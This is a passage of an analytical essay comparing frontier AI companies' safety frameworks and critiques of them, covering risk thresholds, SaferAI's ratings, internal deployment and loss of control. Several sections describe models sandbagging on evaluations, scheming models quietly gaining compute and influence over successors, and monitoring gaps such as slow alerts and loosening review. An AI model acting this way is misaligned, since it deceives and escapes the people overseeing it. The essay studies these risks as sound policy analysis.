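| OpenAI | Capability Threshold | Do safeguards "sufficiently minimize the associated risk"? |

The table, which reflects the frameworks of 2025, shows how a shared vocabulary helps an outsider match each company's terms with its rivals' and see where in the process each company makes its decision. But the words "appropriately", "adequately" and "sufficiently" do not specify how much risk a company accepts, so two companies could give the same answer about very different levels of danger.

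The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) compares member companies' thresholds for cyberattack. Amazon's threshold covers help given to a moderately skilled attacker, such as someone with an undergraduate's understanding of the subject. Microsoft's "high" level starts with attackers of low to medium skill, and Google DeepMind's threshold does not specify the attacker. Differences like these are much easier to spot and question when the companies use the same template.

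The same report acknowledges that much still can't be compared across companies. Companies describe uplift (how much a model increases a person's chance of causing harm) as "significant", "meaningful" or "material" without defining those words. They also use different tests. A partial list of the public benchmarks that members cite includes nine, of which seven are listed for only one company and none for all six.

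A common vocabulary also makes it easier for companies to warn one another. In March 2025 the Forum's members agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and "capabilities of concern". This could help if one company notices a hazard the others have missed, but the Forum's examples of concerning capabilities are weapons, cyberattack and autonomy, which the frameworks already cover.

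### Why one company's safeguards are not enough

If one model refuses to help a terrorist, he can try another model of similar ability. Google DeepMind, as the Forum quotes its framework, recommends some of its measures to the whole industry and says their "social value is significantly reduced if not broadly applied". Anthropic says it could put its ASL-3 safeguards in place alone at reasonable expense, but it believes that stronger ones may be impossible without collective action. As an example, it cites a RAND report, which found that protecting model weights from the most capable state attackers was not yet possible and would probably need help from national security agencies.

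Anthropic also credits its policy with encouraging OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt broadly similar ones, and notes that some companies have since built classifiers like its own to guard against bioweapons. This is the "race to the top" that Amodei hoped for, although Anthropic is judging its own influence.

Companies also need to agree on what they measure risk against. A developer can use a fixed baseline, such as the tools available in 2023, but may fall behind less careful rivals. It can instead consider only marginal risk, which is the risk its model adds to that already posed by competitors' models and other tools. The Frontier Model Forum warns that this allows "risk creep", in which many small increases add up. If ten models in turn each raised the chance of a catastrophe by 3%, they would together raise it by about a third, even if every developer could truthfully call its own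 contribution small. A fixed baseline that every company kept to would prevent this without putting any of them at a disadvantage.

This is a strong argument for common safeguards against misuse. It is a weaker argument for common safeguards against misconduct by a model inside its developer's own systems, because the developer can do much to prevent that on its own. The argument also doesn't require companies to share a list of hazards or a way of finding them. They could hold one another to the same security standard for model weights and still look for dangers in different places. Karnofsky points out that many threat models call for the same protections, so good security might help even against risks nobody has thought of yet.

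### Why the list of hazards is short

The Forum's members deliberately limit their frameworks to the most severe harms, as extra scrutiny on top of broader policies. The Forum's four criteria for including a risk closely match OpenAI's five, except that the Forum does not require a risk to be measurable. It also sets a lower threshold for economic damage, at tens rather than hundreds of billions of dollars.

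The case for limiting frameworks to a few extreme risks rests largely on their power to stop a release. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), an essay giving his personal views, Karnofsky warns against safety measures that impose heavy burdens for little benefit. Employees may follow the letter of such rules but ignore their purpose, and the backlash can discredit safety work in general. If every complaint about a biased answer could halt a launch, managers would soon want to weaken the policy. The Forum adds that governments in different countries generally recognise the extreme risks, whereas cultures may differ over other harms.

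Karnofsky's other reason is that if-then commitments suit dangers that a developer has to prevent because responding afterwards would be too late. For harms that build up through many small incidents, he thinks it may be better to notice them and react than to guess at thresholds in advance.

These are good reasons for treating harms differently. But they justify leaving a harm out of a framework only if another policy deals with it well, and nobody can judge that from the frameworks alone. Companies also disagree about which harms to include. Meta's framework, for example, covers widespread economic damage from fraud and scams, which would normally come from many separate crimes.

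The Forum's criteria do not explain every gap, either. In its cyber report, the Forum notes that frameworks generally set no thresholds for helping highly skilled, well-resourced attackers, who may be able to do the most harm. It suggests that such attackers may gain less from AI at first and pay more attention to international norms. Those are reasons to worry less about them, but the danger could still be severe, credible and sudden.

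### What agreement among developers is worth

In its cyber report, the Frontier Model Forum finds that its members' thresholds typically cover two abilities: helping people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, and conducting whole attacks without human involvement. It takes this as a sign of an emerging consensus in the cybersecurity community. But the report draws on discussions among the members, and its comparison includes only thresholds they agree on, so the consensus is weak evidence that they have picked the right abilities.

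The Frontier Model Forum's members also have an interest in standards they can meet. Its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) lists a board with one person from each company, four of the six of whom work in policy or public affairs. That does not show that the Forum has weakened any standard. Karnofsky, however, describes how a similar interest can affect judgement inside a single company. Under Anthropic's old policy, declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could have forced a pause and badly damaged the business. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the relevant capabilities, although he does not think the company made unreasonable decisions. If other developers feel the same pressure, they will tend to err in the same direction, so sharing their findings will not correct the errors.

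Some evidence suggests that the Forum isn't only trying to make its members look safe. It openly discusses undefined terms and risk creep, and it says the public should help decide how much risk is acceptable. Its founding members and several philanthropic donors also paid for a $12 million research fund, which supported an outside group's test of whether models can troubleshoot work with viruses. Regulators and academics can now use the test's 322 questions to check the companies' models.

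Karnofsky thinks agreement among developers is not enough. He wants government safety institutes and civil society groups to propose their own thresholds as a check on the companies, and he thinks the law should eventually be stricter than the rules developers would set for themselves. But he has also found that policymakers care a great deal about feasibility and can much more easily require what companies already do. A modest industry standard may therefore limit what the law requires, at least for a time.

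### Frameworks as drafts

Defenders reply that frameworks are meant to be revised. In 2024 Karnofsky called the work "experimenting and prototyping" and said that many of the tests and safeguards of the time might look ill-conceived within a year or two. Williams and Freund likewise argue that the industry should not settle on one approach too early. Revisions can also change which dangers a framework covers. Anthropic's 2026 rewrite, for example, added sabotage by a model and removed radiological and nuclear weapons.

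The freedom to revise also weakens the original bargain. The worried colleague accepted a rule that required nothing at first because it promised strong action later. If the developer can weaken the promised action as its trigger approaches, only the worried colleague loses out. In the same rewrite, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause if it could not make a model safe enough. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, counts this among many commitments the company has abandoned.

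Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, answers that a pause by one company was never a main goal and that Anthropic had always reserved the right to change its policy. He accepts that the company gave the impression of a firmer promise. He thinks critics should judge each change on its merits, because a rigid commitment that proves mistaken can make it harder to do the right thing.

Someone outside the company has to do that judging. Karnofsky expects outsiders to compare the risk reports he hopes more developers will publish, and to put pressure on developers whose reports are poor. He adds that the strength of this pressure will depend on how worried people are about AI in general.

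## Critics who share the fear of catastrophe but reject the method

By December 2025 SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI companies' risk management, had compared the published frameworks, much as Karnofsky hopes outsiders will compare risk reports. Its researchers take engineered pandemics and uncontrollable AI as seriously as the companies do, but object that the companies have adopted little of what aviation, nuclear power and finance have learned over decades about managing rare disasters. Other critics think the companies look for danger too late. The template relies heavily on tests before release, but by then a model may already be writing code and running experiments inside the company that built it.

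### How SaferAI marked the twelve frameworks

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored all twelve published frameworks against 65 weighted criteria. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identification, or how a company finds out what could go wrong; analysis, or how much risk it accepts and how it measures whether it has exceeded that limit; treatment, or its safeguards; and governance, or who decides and who checks the decision. A company gets 0% on a criterion it never mentions, and less credit for saying it "may" do something than for promising that it will. Three researchers looked at each score, and SaferAI published the reasons for all of them.

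| Company | Identification | Analysis | Treatment | Governance | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
| G42 | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% | 24% |
| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 7% | 13% | 28% | 25% | 18% |
| Amazon | 11% | 16% | 23% | 21% | 18% |
| xAI | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% | 16% |
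| Nvidia | 14% | 11% | 14% | 23% | 16% |
| Magic | 12% | 14% | 8% | 10% | 11% |
| Naver | 7% | 7% | 8% | 18% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% | 8% |
| *Median* | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% | 18% |
| *Best mark on every criterion* | 47% | 39% | 54% | 75% | 54% |

The last row describes an imaginary company that copies whichever of the twelve does best on each criterion. It would score 54%, three times the median. It is hard to argue that these stronger commitments are impossible, because at least one company has already put each of them in writing. But some companies may find that easier than others, since a company with less capable models may never have to act on its promises. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the best mark went to a company outside the five leading developers.

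The gap between the median and the best marks is widest for governance. Board risk committees, risk officers and internal auditors are long established in banking and aviation, so AI companies could adopt them now. Yet seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit, and only Anthropic, with its Responsible Scaling Officer, scored above 25% for having a senior executive in charge of risk. SaferAI disputes the assumption that the developer can judge the danger. Other high-risk industries separate the people who assess a risk from those who would profit by ignoring it. For risk analysis, even the best practices combined score only 39%, perhaps because nobody has yet developed good ones.

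The usual reply is that the field is young. Stelling and colleagues largely accept this and call their benchmark aspirational. The memo *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) compares five frameworks with international risk-management standards and finds weaknesses in both. Companies often don't define risk, justify their thresholds, or explain how test results translate into likelihood and severity. The standards cover all of this, but they are abstract, were not written for frontier AI, and rarely provide for outside testing, which several frameworks do. The International Organization for Standardization also reviews its standards only every five years. The two groups are not fully independent, since three of the memo's authors, including Gealy, work at SaferAI.

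Flexible wording gives a company that is still learning the room it needs to change its mind. But it does little to help outsiders hold the company to its word, because nobody can catch a company breaking a promise that it "may consider" a pause. Stelling and colleagues conclude that the current texts suit experimentation better than accountability.

Another reply is that SaferAI graded companies' documents rather than their conduct, so a careless company that promises a lot could outscore a careful one that publishes little. xAI, for example, promised to share test results but released its Grok 4 model without the usual report. The grades also reflect only whether a company describes a process, not whether the process is good. A company could get full credit for a precise threshold that is set too high to catch anything.

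The ranking also depends on what is counted. SaferAI puts Meta one point ahead of Google DeepMind, while AI Lab Watch, a scorecard that also considers evidence from outside the frameworks, gives Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. SaferAI also discloses in its study that it helped write the framework of G42, which came third. Small differences in rank mean little. The marks at or near zero are more reliable, since anyone can check the text for the missing commitment. Three of these gaps are industry-wide: unknown risks, a stated risk tolerance, and measures against loss of control.

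### Dangers on nobody's list

SaferAI gave nine of the twelve companies zero for their efforts to find dangers they had not already named, and gave the other three no more than 10%. It was looking for something like open-ended red-teaming, in which experts probe a model without a list of suspected faults. Anthropic described such work in 2022 but does not commit to continuing it in its framework. In 2023 OpenAI pledged to keep searching for unknown unknowns and dedicated a workstream to it, but SaferAI found no equivalent in the second version of its framework. Meta commits to adding new kinds of risk to its assessments only once a model could enable somebody to carry out a whole threat scenario, when the warning may come too late.

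This gap undermines the assumption that danger lies in a few identifiable domains. Collman, Rogero and Brewer took the point further in their 2025 essay *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*. It appeared in a series from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit whose researchers have long warned that superhuman AI could end in disaster, but it represents only the writers' own views. They compare AI development to crossing a minefield. A sensible person avoids the mines he can detect, tries to get better at detecting them, and takes precautions against the ones he can't detect. They argue that the companies do some of the first, less of the second and almost none of the third.

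The essay's best example is persuasion. Anthropic leaves out highly persuasive AI because it is too poorly understood, yet promises a compelling case that it has overlooked no substantial threat. Collman and colleagues argue that it cannot do both, since poor understanding of a danger is not evidence that the danger is small. Anthropic would have had a reason to leave persuasion out if it had claimed that the chance of a persuasion catastrophe was below some stated figure.

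A list can also fail even if every item on it is correct, because abilities tend to improve together. A model that reaches one threshold may have gained an unlisted ability at the same time, and safeguards built for the listed danger may not protect against the other. Google DeepMind's method of finding the minimum abilities needed for a harm has a related weakness, because several different abilities might each be enough. Collman and colleagues suggest that someone could engineer a pathogen with a model that had deep practical knowledge of biology, or with one that was exceptionally good at learning new skills, or at planning and delegating. A company that tested only for biological knowledge could miss a model with either of the other abilities.

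Kasirzadeh (2024) had found similar faults the year before in *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks*. The paper treated Anthropic's first policy as a measuring instrument, like a questionnaire psychologists use to measure something they cannot observe directly. On this view, the policy used test results to measure catastrophic risk and expressed the result as an AI Safety Level. Such an instrument is *valid* if it measures what it is meant to, and *reliable* if different people using it get the same answer.

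Kasirzadeh doubted that it was valid, partly because the policy counted only catastrophes "directly caused by an AI model". An attacker might combine several models, each safe by itself, using one to get a step that another refused to provide. AI might also contribute to a disaster indirectly, for instance by setting off an arms race that ended in conflict. These cases weaken the assumption that danger comes from capabilities, at least if a company measures one model at a time. Harm that accumulates across many systems also doesn't fit the assumption that a catastrophe is a sudden, severe event.

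Kasirzadeh also complained that Anthropic had left its higher safety levels undefined, which allowed it to put off the hardest questions. SaferAI's ratings suggest that this was still partly true in 2025. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy did not specify the security its ASL-4 standard would require.

Kasirzadeh proposed that companies guard against dangers they cannot describe by allowing a larger margin for error: stricter thresholds, longer testing, and release in small stages with a fresh assessment at each one. Within weeks, however, Anthropic dropped its fixed safety margin. Larger margins also cause more false alarms, which raise costs. Critics who think an unknown catastrophe is likely will still consider larger margins worthwhile, and the companies have not shown why they aren't.

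### How much risk is acceptable

A risk tolerance is the maximum risk a company says it will accept, expressed as a likelihood and a severity. SaferAI gives the example of a less than 1% chance per year of more than $500 million in economic damage. None of the twelve companies states a tolerance in this form. OpenAI and xAI put figures on severity (xAI's are more than a hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage), but neither gives the probability it would accept. Meta scored highest on risk tolerance, with 22%, because it describes the outcomes it wants to prevent in each domain.

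SaferAI's scheme bases the if-then rule on the company's risk tolerance. The company first decides how much risk it will accept, then pairs a capability threshold with a measurable standard for its safeguards, such as a jailbreak success rate below 1%. It must then show that a model at that threshold, with those safeguards, stays within the tolerance. Google DeepMind gives some reasons for matching security levels to capability levels, but no company makes the full argument. Without it, outsiders know which safeguards a company will add but not how much risk will remain.

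Collman and colleagues want companies to publish numbers for several points at which protection could fail. A company might fail to anticipate a dangerous ability, detect it or contain it. Suppose, for illustration, that a model has such an ability, and the company has a 90% chance of anticipating it, a 90% chance of detecting it if anticipated, and a 90% chance of containing it once detected. The chance that all three steps succeed is 0.9³, or about 73%, so the company fails more than one time in four. Even with 99% at every step, it would fail about 3% of the time. A company that looks at each step separately could easily overestimate how safe it is.

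One objection is that such figures would be falsely precise, and work by researchers who want stricter risk management partly supports it. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) explain why they did not try to calculate the chance of losing control of an AI system. Analysts of cyberattacks have a standard catalogue of the steps in an attack and decades of data on real attackers, but for loss of control there are no agreed steps, no past catastrophes to count, and only immature tests of what models tend to do. One of the four researchers works at SaferAI, so the people asking for numbers know this difficulty well.

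Collman and colleagues reply that good engineers put a number on uncertainty even when the number is a guess, and then improve it. If the estimate is vague, they say, the company should show how vague. They suspect that companies avoid this because an honest total would alarm investors and governments, but they offer little direct evidence of that motive. They also believe that superhuman AI built with today's understanding would most likely end in disaster, so they expect any honest number to be high.

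Much of this dispute goes away if one separates the level of risk a company will tolerate from its estimate of the risk a model poses. Estimates for loss of control may well be worthless today, but a company can choose a tolerance without any data. Stating that tolerance as a number would show whether two companies that both call their risk "acceptable" mean one chance in a hundred or one in a hundred thousand, though it would not show whether a particular model was safe.

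A stated tolerance would also make it easier to notice when a company lowers its standards. Version 2 of Google DeepMind's framework had a threshold for models that substantially speed up AI progress, for example to twice the rate of 2020 to 2024. Version 3 refers instead to "historical rates" and omits the example. The company may have had a good reason for the change, but Stelling and colleagues found no explanation. They credit Anthropic with explaining at length why it dropped its pledge to pause.

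The companies also decide alone what counts as a catastrophe. Kasirzadeh asked who has the authority to set the threshold at 10,000 or 100,000 deaths, and warned that a developer could choose a high figure to escape stricter rules. Almost all of the twelve companies scored zero for seeking outside advice on their risk tolerance. An expert panel could help a company judge whether a test is accurate, but how many lives the company may put at risk is not a technical question. The assumption that the developer can judge the danger looks weakest on this question.

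### When a model can recognise a test

The companies acknowledge that a test can miss an ability, but Collman and colleagues complain that their decisions don't take this doubt into account. Where Anthropic writes that its ASL-2 safeguards are appropriate for its models, Collman and colleagues would insert "we believe". They also point out that OpenAI's first framework let staff investigate and overrule a worrying result, but gave them no way to discover that a reassuring result was wrong. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have a rule of acting on a danger they can't rule out, but this is only a partial answer because the rule doesn't apply when a test finds no sign of danger.

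Any imperfect test can underestimate a model's abilities, but a capable model may also sandbag, which means working out that it is being tested and deliberately doing badly. Improving the test may not solve this, because the model may find a way to hide its abilities from the new test too. Collman and colleagues worry that testers may have only a short period in which they can detect a dangerous ability before models learn to conceal it, and they cannot rule out that there will be no such period.

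Another hypothetical calculation shows how much sandbagging could mislead a company. Before testing, the company thinks there is a 10% chance that its model is dangerous. Its test flags 80% of dangerous models and, by mistake, 20% of harmless ones. If the model passes, the chance that it is dangerous falls to about 2.7%. But if dangerous models recognise the test and hold back, so that it flags only 20% of them, a pass leaves the chance at 10% and the company has learned nothing. Unless it knows about the sandbagging, it will still believe the chance is 2.7%.

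The possibility that a model could sandbag, or deliberately underperform on tests, challenges the assumption that tests will reveal danger in time. A model that is weak at planning and deception probably can't sandbag well, so its test results are fairly trustworthy. Results deserve less trust as models become more capable, which is also when a company most needs those results.

Once a company can no longer show that a model lacks a dangerous ability, it needs evidence that the model won't use that ability, or would be stopped early if it tried. SaferAI lists the lack of such evidence as the third industry-wide gap. For measures meant to provide it for loss of control, the median score was 6%, and the highest was OpenAI's 30%. Anthropic promised an "affirmative case" that it had dealt with the risk but did not say how it would make one. Google DeepMind wrote that it was researching approaches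 to its most serious misalignment level. OpenAI listed properties that a safe model should have but gave no way to measure them.

Stelling and colleagues concede that this may reflect honest uncertainty about an unsolved problem. They are probably right, and a company that invented a precise safeguard to get a better score would do more harm than good. But for this danger, the template's "then" is still mostly a plan to do research. Because the template assumes that danger comes from capabilities, a company can put off asking what a model is inclined to do until the model is already capable, and by then the company has few safeguards to rely on.

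### A model at work before its release

Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI models, made the fullest early case that companies were neglecting their own use of AI. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines internal deployment as making an AI system available only to its developer. Stix and colleagues argue that the most advanced models will always be deployed internally first, and that some may never be released. If a developer's models can do the work of its scarce researchers, each improvement puts it further ahead, so it may prefer to keep its best model to itself.

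Stix and colleagues expect internal use of a model to differ from public use. The model may run with fewer safeguards and wider permissions, and may have access to systems that customers' copies can't reach. The company may also use it for AI research, where it can influence later models. They acknowledge that there was no public evidence either way on how carefully companies treated such models, so their argument in 2025 was based on incentives and opportunities rather than evidence of neglect.

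The report describes two dangers. In one, a company automates its research, perhaps including its safety research, with a model that it doesn't know is *scheming*, or secretly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. The model gains computing resources and influence over its successors while its overseers see only useful work. In the other, the model does what the company wants. Internal research speeds up so much that the company gains enormous power before the public or the government notices, and democratic institutions have no time to respond.

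Both cases contradict the assumption that danger arises mainly when a model is released or stolen. Collman and colleagues had noticed the same assumption in the version of Google DeepMind's framework then in force. It listed the automation of AI research as a form of misuse, which implied that the threat came from outsiders who got hold of the model. Collman and colleagues thought disaster was more likely to come from a leading developer building something nobody could control, and protection against thieves or malicious customers would not prevent that.

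*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) contrasts public releases with companies' internal use of their models. When a released model misbehaves, outsiders see it, and companies often respond by improving the model. According to the paper, internal use produces no such public signals, although decisions about it shape the models that everyone else will later use.

Stix and colleagues at Apollo found that other industries are regulated before a product reaches the public. The rules for dangerous pathogens, new chemicals and pesticides, among others, cover who may handle a substance inside the laboratory and what the authorities must know about it. They recommend similar rules for AI, to extend the frameworks rather than replace them. Companies would test for scheming before any internal use, limit access to people who need it, set up one body to oversee internal deployment and another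 to enforce the rules, and share their findings with selected government agencies.

The 2025 frameworks of OpenAI and Google DeepMind already cover some large-scale internal use. But these rules apply only once a model reaches a capability threshold, so they depend on the same tests that a scheming model might fool. They are also limited to "large-scale" use, and one model with access to the right systems could do serious damage in smaller-scale use.

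OpenAI went further after its agents attacked the platform Hugging Face in July 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* reported OpenAI's view that developing and testing models internally becomes riskier as the models become more capable. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). That requirement would apply before internal use, the stage on which Apollo had concentrated. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, a post dated November 2026, describes separate protections for research, internal deployment and public release.

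These documents weaken the claim that companies ignore internal use, but they concede that the critics were right to focus on it. The September proposal is a set of early guidelines that OpenAI was still working to codify. OpenAI calls full safety cases an aspiration and doubts that it can yet make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

### Faults that no test of the model would find

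A company could test its models honestly before both internal use and release, and still lose control of them. Carlucci and colleagues looked for ways this might happen with agents that write code for their own developer. They consider control lost when people can no longer reliably check, reverse or stop an AI's changes in time to prevent serious harm. They used methods from systems safety, a branch of engineering which holds that accidents can come from how people, machines and rules interact, even if no part has failed.

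They had no access to a real company's operations, so they describe a generic developer based on public documents. This developer takes precautions. It records and monitors what its agents do, restricts where they can run code, and normally has a person review the agents' work before it enters the company's software.

The first method, Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA), treats the published frameworks and related documents as the design of a control system. The analyst checks that someone is responsible for every action and receives the information needed to take it. This revealed about 50 places where the design was incomplete or inconsistent. For example, the documents identified someone who could expand a model's use, but no one responsible for pausing or restricting it, reporting incidents, or keeping the access rules up to date. Real companies may well have such people,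 but an outsider cannot confirm it.

In Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), analysts start with the actions meant to keep a system safe and work out how each could go wrong. For example, even if monitoring works and the safety team makes the right decision, an order to shut down an agent could come too late because the alert sat in a queue or the team needed someone's approval. Short delays can be serious because software can act quickly. OpenAI's new monitoring system is designed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting suspicious activity, according to Infosecurity Magazine. At one command every ten seconds, an agent would run 180 commands in that time.

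The last method, the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), is used to find trouble that builds up while everyone does an acceptable job. Carlucci and colleagues found four such patterns, and the most worrying is a gradual loosening of several controls at once. Staff grant exceptions to the rules, switch off alarms that never seem to detect anything, and review more code in the same time. Each change is reasonable, but all are responses to the same pressure to work faster, and all reduce safety.

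Such drift compounds when a system relies on several checks. If three independent checks each miss 10% of harmful changes, together they miss 0.1³, or one in a thousand. If each check slips until it misses 30%, together they miss 0.3³, or 27 in a thousand. Tripling each check's miss rate therefore makes the system's miss rate 27 times higher. Real checks are rarely independent, so these invented figures usually understate how much a real system would miss.

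One reason is that the agent explains its own work. A reviewer who reads the explanation alongside the code tends to check whether the code does what the agent intended, and may not ask whether it should do that. As the agent writes more of the company's tests and documentation, any systematic bias it has will also spread into the material that reviewers use to judge its work and spot mistakes. The remaining pattern appears suddenly, when the company replaces the model with a better one and the monitoring is still tuned to the old model's habits.

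A company could run every test in its framework on such an agent without learning how carefully reviewers read, how many exceptions have piled up, or how long an alert takes to reach someone with the authority to act. The study therefore challenges the assumption that danger comes from capabilities, since the same model could be safe in one company and unsafe in another. It also challenges the assumption that danger arrives as a sudden event, because a company can lose control over months without any moment that would trigger an if-then rule.

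Carlucci and colleagues' evidence is weaker than their reasoning, because they show how these failures could happen but not that they have. Other analysts might draw the system differently and find other hazards. The team used language models to suggest some of the scenarios and patterns. They dropped two patterns, one because it was unrealistic given the developer's safeguards and the other because it amounted to ordinary software quality control. FRAM also assumes that people and systems are doing their best, so it is of little use for studying a scheming model of the kind Apollo fears.

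Carlucci and colleagues recommend these methods in addition to model tests. Developers would also report regularly on how their controls are working: how long it takes to act on an alert, how much agent-written code each reviewer handles, and how old the exceptions to the rules are. Because the details could help an attacker, the public would see only summaries, and an auditor would see the full record in confidence.

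## Critics who say the danger lies elsewhere

SaferAI, Apollo and the essayists in MIRI's series largely agree with the companies about what the worst outcomes are and want better ways to prevent them. Other critics disagree, and think the most serious danger lies in how institutions use AI or in who controls it, rather than in what a single model can do. They think a company could therefore run every test in its framework and keep every promise without addressing that danger.

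### Risks without an owner

The idea of an *orphan risk* began as advice for entrepreneurs at Arizona State University, where Andrew Maynard studies risk and new technology. Arizona State University (2020) used the term for risks that are "hard to quantify and easy to ignore" but tend to cause trouble later. The guide *Orphan risks* (Arizona State University, 2020) treats risk as a threat to something people value, so a loss of trust, privacy or independence counts even if it injures nobody.

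Maynard's *Orphan risks at the frontier of artificial intelligence*, published on his website Future of Being Human in July 2026, looks for orphan risks at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. Many AI companies now describe what could go wrong both in a framework they chose to write and in documents that explain how they comply with the law. Maynard compares both kinds of document from 2023 to 2026. Because they are dated and old versions survive, he can see when a company adds a risk to its list and when it removes one. He uses the term "safety differential" for the gap between the risks a company selects for itself and those that regulators select for it.

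Maynard's main example of a risk without an owner is harmful manipulation. OpenAI tracked persuasion in its first framework, dropped it in the second, and restored much of it in May 2026 in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet new legal requirements. Maynard sees little evidence that manipulation suddenly became more likely in between, and concludes that regulators had begun to influence the list of tracked risks. Most of the frameworks that companies wrote voluntarily still omit manipulation, although Google DeepMind's includes it.

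He identifies four filters that determine which risks a company keeps in its own framework: measurability, severity, auditability and competitive cost. Two of these match OpenAI's published criteria. No company gives competitive cost as a reason for leaving a risk out. Comparing the documents provides good evidence of which risks the companies left out, but it cannot establish that competitive cost was a reason.

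Calling persuasion an "orphan" may also be too strong. When OpenAI dropped it from its framework, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) said it would be handled through published rules for model behaviour, limits on using OpenAI's tools for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. Maynard accepts that these measures are real but objects that they are discretionary, with no published thresholds, no responses promised in advance and no series of public versions for outsiders to compare.

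OpenAI's compliance document only partly restores manipulation as a risk. It divides cyberattack, weapons and loss of control into three tiers of increasing danger, but has no tiers for manipulation. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and thinks that monitoring after release may work better than testing before it. The company has a reasonable case, since an influence operation depends on who is posting what to whom, which a test of the model won't reveal. But without tiers, nobody can say what finding would make OpenAI act.

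Maynard discloses that he built the paper on a draft by Fable 5, a model from Anthropic, one of the four companies he examines. He then spent three days rewriting it himself.

### Who decides how many deaths are acceptable

Maynard wants companies to take responsibility for more kinds of risk. Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, think AI companies have already taken on a decision that belongs to the public. Their 2025 paper, *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, is mainly about military uses of AI, but they also criticize the frontier frameworks.

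They start from Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later developed some of the first methods of risk analysis for nuclear power. Starr held that in a democracy, technical experts should only estimate the risk, while elected representatives and regulators decide how much of it society will accept. For nuclear power, he recommended an upper limit of about one death a year for every 10,000 people, roughly the risk people accept in everyday life.

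A hypothetical case shows why the expert cannot settle the matter. Suppose a country of 300 million people faces a 1% chance each year of an AI-assisted attack that would kill 10,000. That averages 100 deaths a year, or one for every three million people, which is 1/300 of Starr's limit. Many citizens would still refuse to accept the risk because the deaths would all come at once. Safety engineers call the yearly chance that any one person dies *individual risk*, and the chance of an event that kills many people *societal risk*. According to Khlaaf and Myers West, democracies have used a mix of the two, and the right mix depends on public values.

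Khlaaf and Myers West accuse AI developers and AI safety organisations of "safety revisionism", by which they mean keeping the vocabulary of safety engineering while changing what the words mean. In a traditional safety case, for example, somebody else has already set the target, and the engineers show that a system meets it for a particular use in a particular setting. Khlaaf and Myers West quote a version of Google DeepMind's framework in which the company would instead use a safety case to set the target.

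Safety engineers also set numerical targets. A Safety Integrity Level limits how often a protective system may fail when needed. Level 1 allows failure 1% to 10% of the time, and Level 4, the strictest, allows 0.001% to 0.01%. Khlaaf and Myers West find no comparable figures in the frontier frameworks.

The scale does not transfer to AI misuse as easily as Khlaaf and Myers West imply. A filter that lets through 1% of attempts to misuse a model would sit at the boundary between Levels 1 and 2. But misuse, unlike a valve failure, involves an attacker who keeps trying. If each attempt were independent, 100 attempts would give him a 63% chance of getting through at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). To get a meaningful failure rate, a company would need to measure how often determined attackers succeed, rather than how often single requests do.

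Khlaaf and Myers West also object to testing general abilities at all. Aviation regulators certify a particular design of aircraft for particular conditions, and no test exists for a "generic" vehicle. By the same reasoning, a high or low score on a set of general tasks is weak evidence of whether a model is safe in a military command system. The companies could answer that their tests are meant to show what a stranger could do with the model. But Khlaaf and Myers West argue that misuse is not a new problem, since governments have dealt with nuclear proliferation and cybercrime for decades.

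Khlaaf and Myers West's most serious charge is that talk of an arms race with China and of speculative "existential" risks has helped bring AI into defence systems under weaker standards than other equipment must meet. As evidence they cite Task Force Lima, which the US Defense Department set up to work out how to evaluate AI models. The task force adopted capability evaluations instead of established defence methods, and the department followed it with a unit for rapid experimentation. This shows that the approach spread to the military, but not that the companies' frameworks were the cause or that the department would have been stricter without them. Their argument about who may set a risk tolerance does not depend on that history, and it goes further than SaferAI's. SaferAI would give a company credit for publishing a number, whereas Khlaaf and Myers West would still consider the number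 illegitimate if the company had chosen it by itself.

### Losing influence without a takeover

The frameworks describe loss of control as something a model does, such as evading its monitors or sabotaging research. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a way people could lose control even if no model ever does such things.

Kulveit and colleagues start from the premise that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well partly because they cannot run without people. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy, and wages and other payments for labour have accounted for about 60% for more than a century. A customer can buy a cup of coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas want to earn money, and can pay for it because he does useful work himself. People also steer these systems deliberately, by voting, striking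 or boycotting. But Kulveit and colleagues think people generally underestimate how much being needed matters, because nobody has yet seen a society that could do without its people.

AI could gradually remove the need for human labour. A firm that insists on human approval for each decision loses business to one that doesn't. Employing people brings taxes, minimum wages and safety rules, but few comparable rules apply to AI, which makes replacing staff even cheaper. Firms and students then stop investing in skills they expect AI to take over, which makes the handover harder to avoid. A government that gets most of its revenue from taxing AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens. If it tries to protect jobs anyway, the companies that gain from automation can spend part of their growing wealth lobbying against it.

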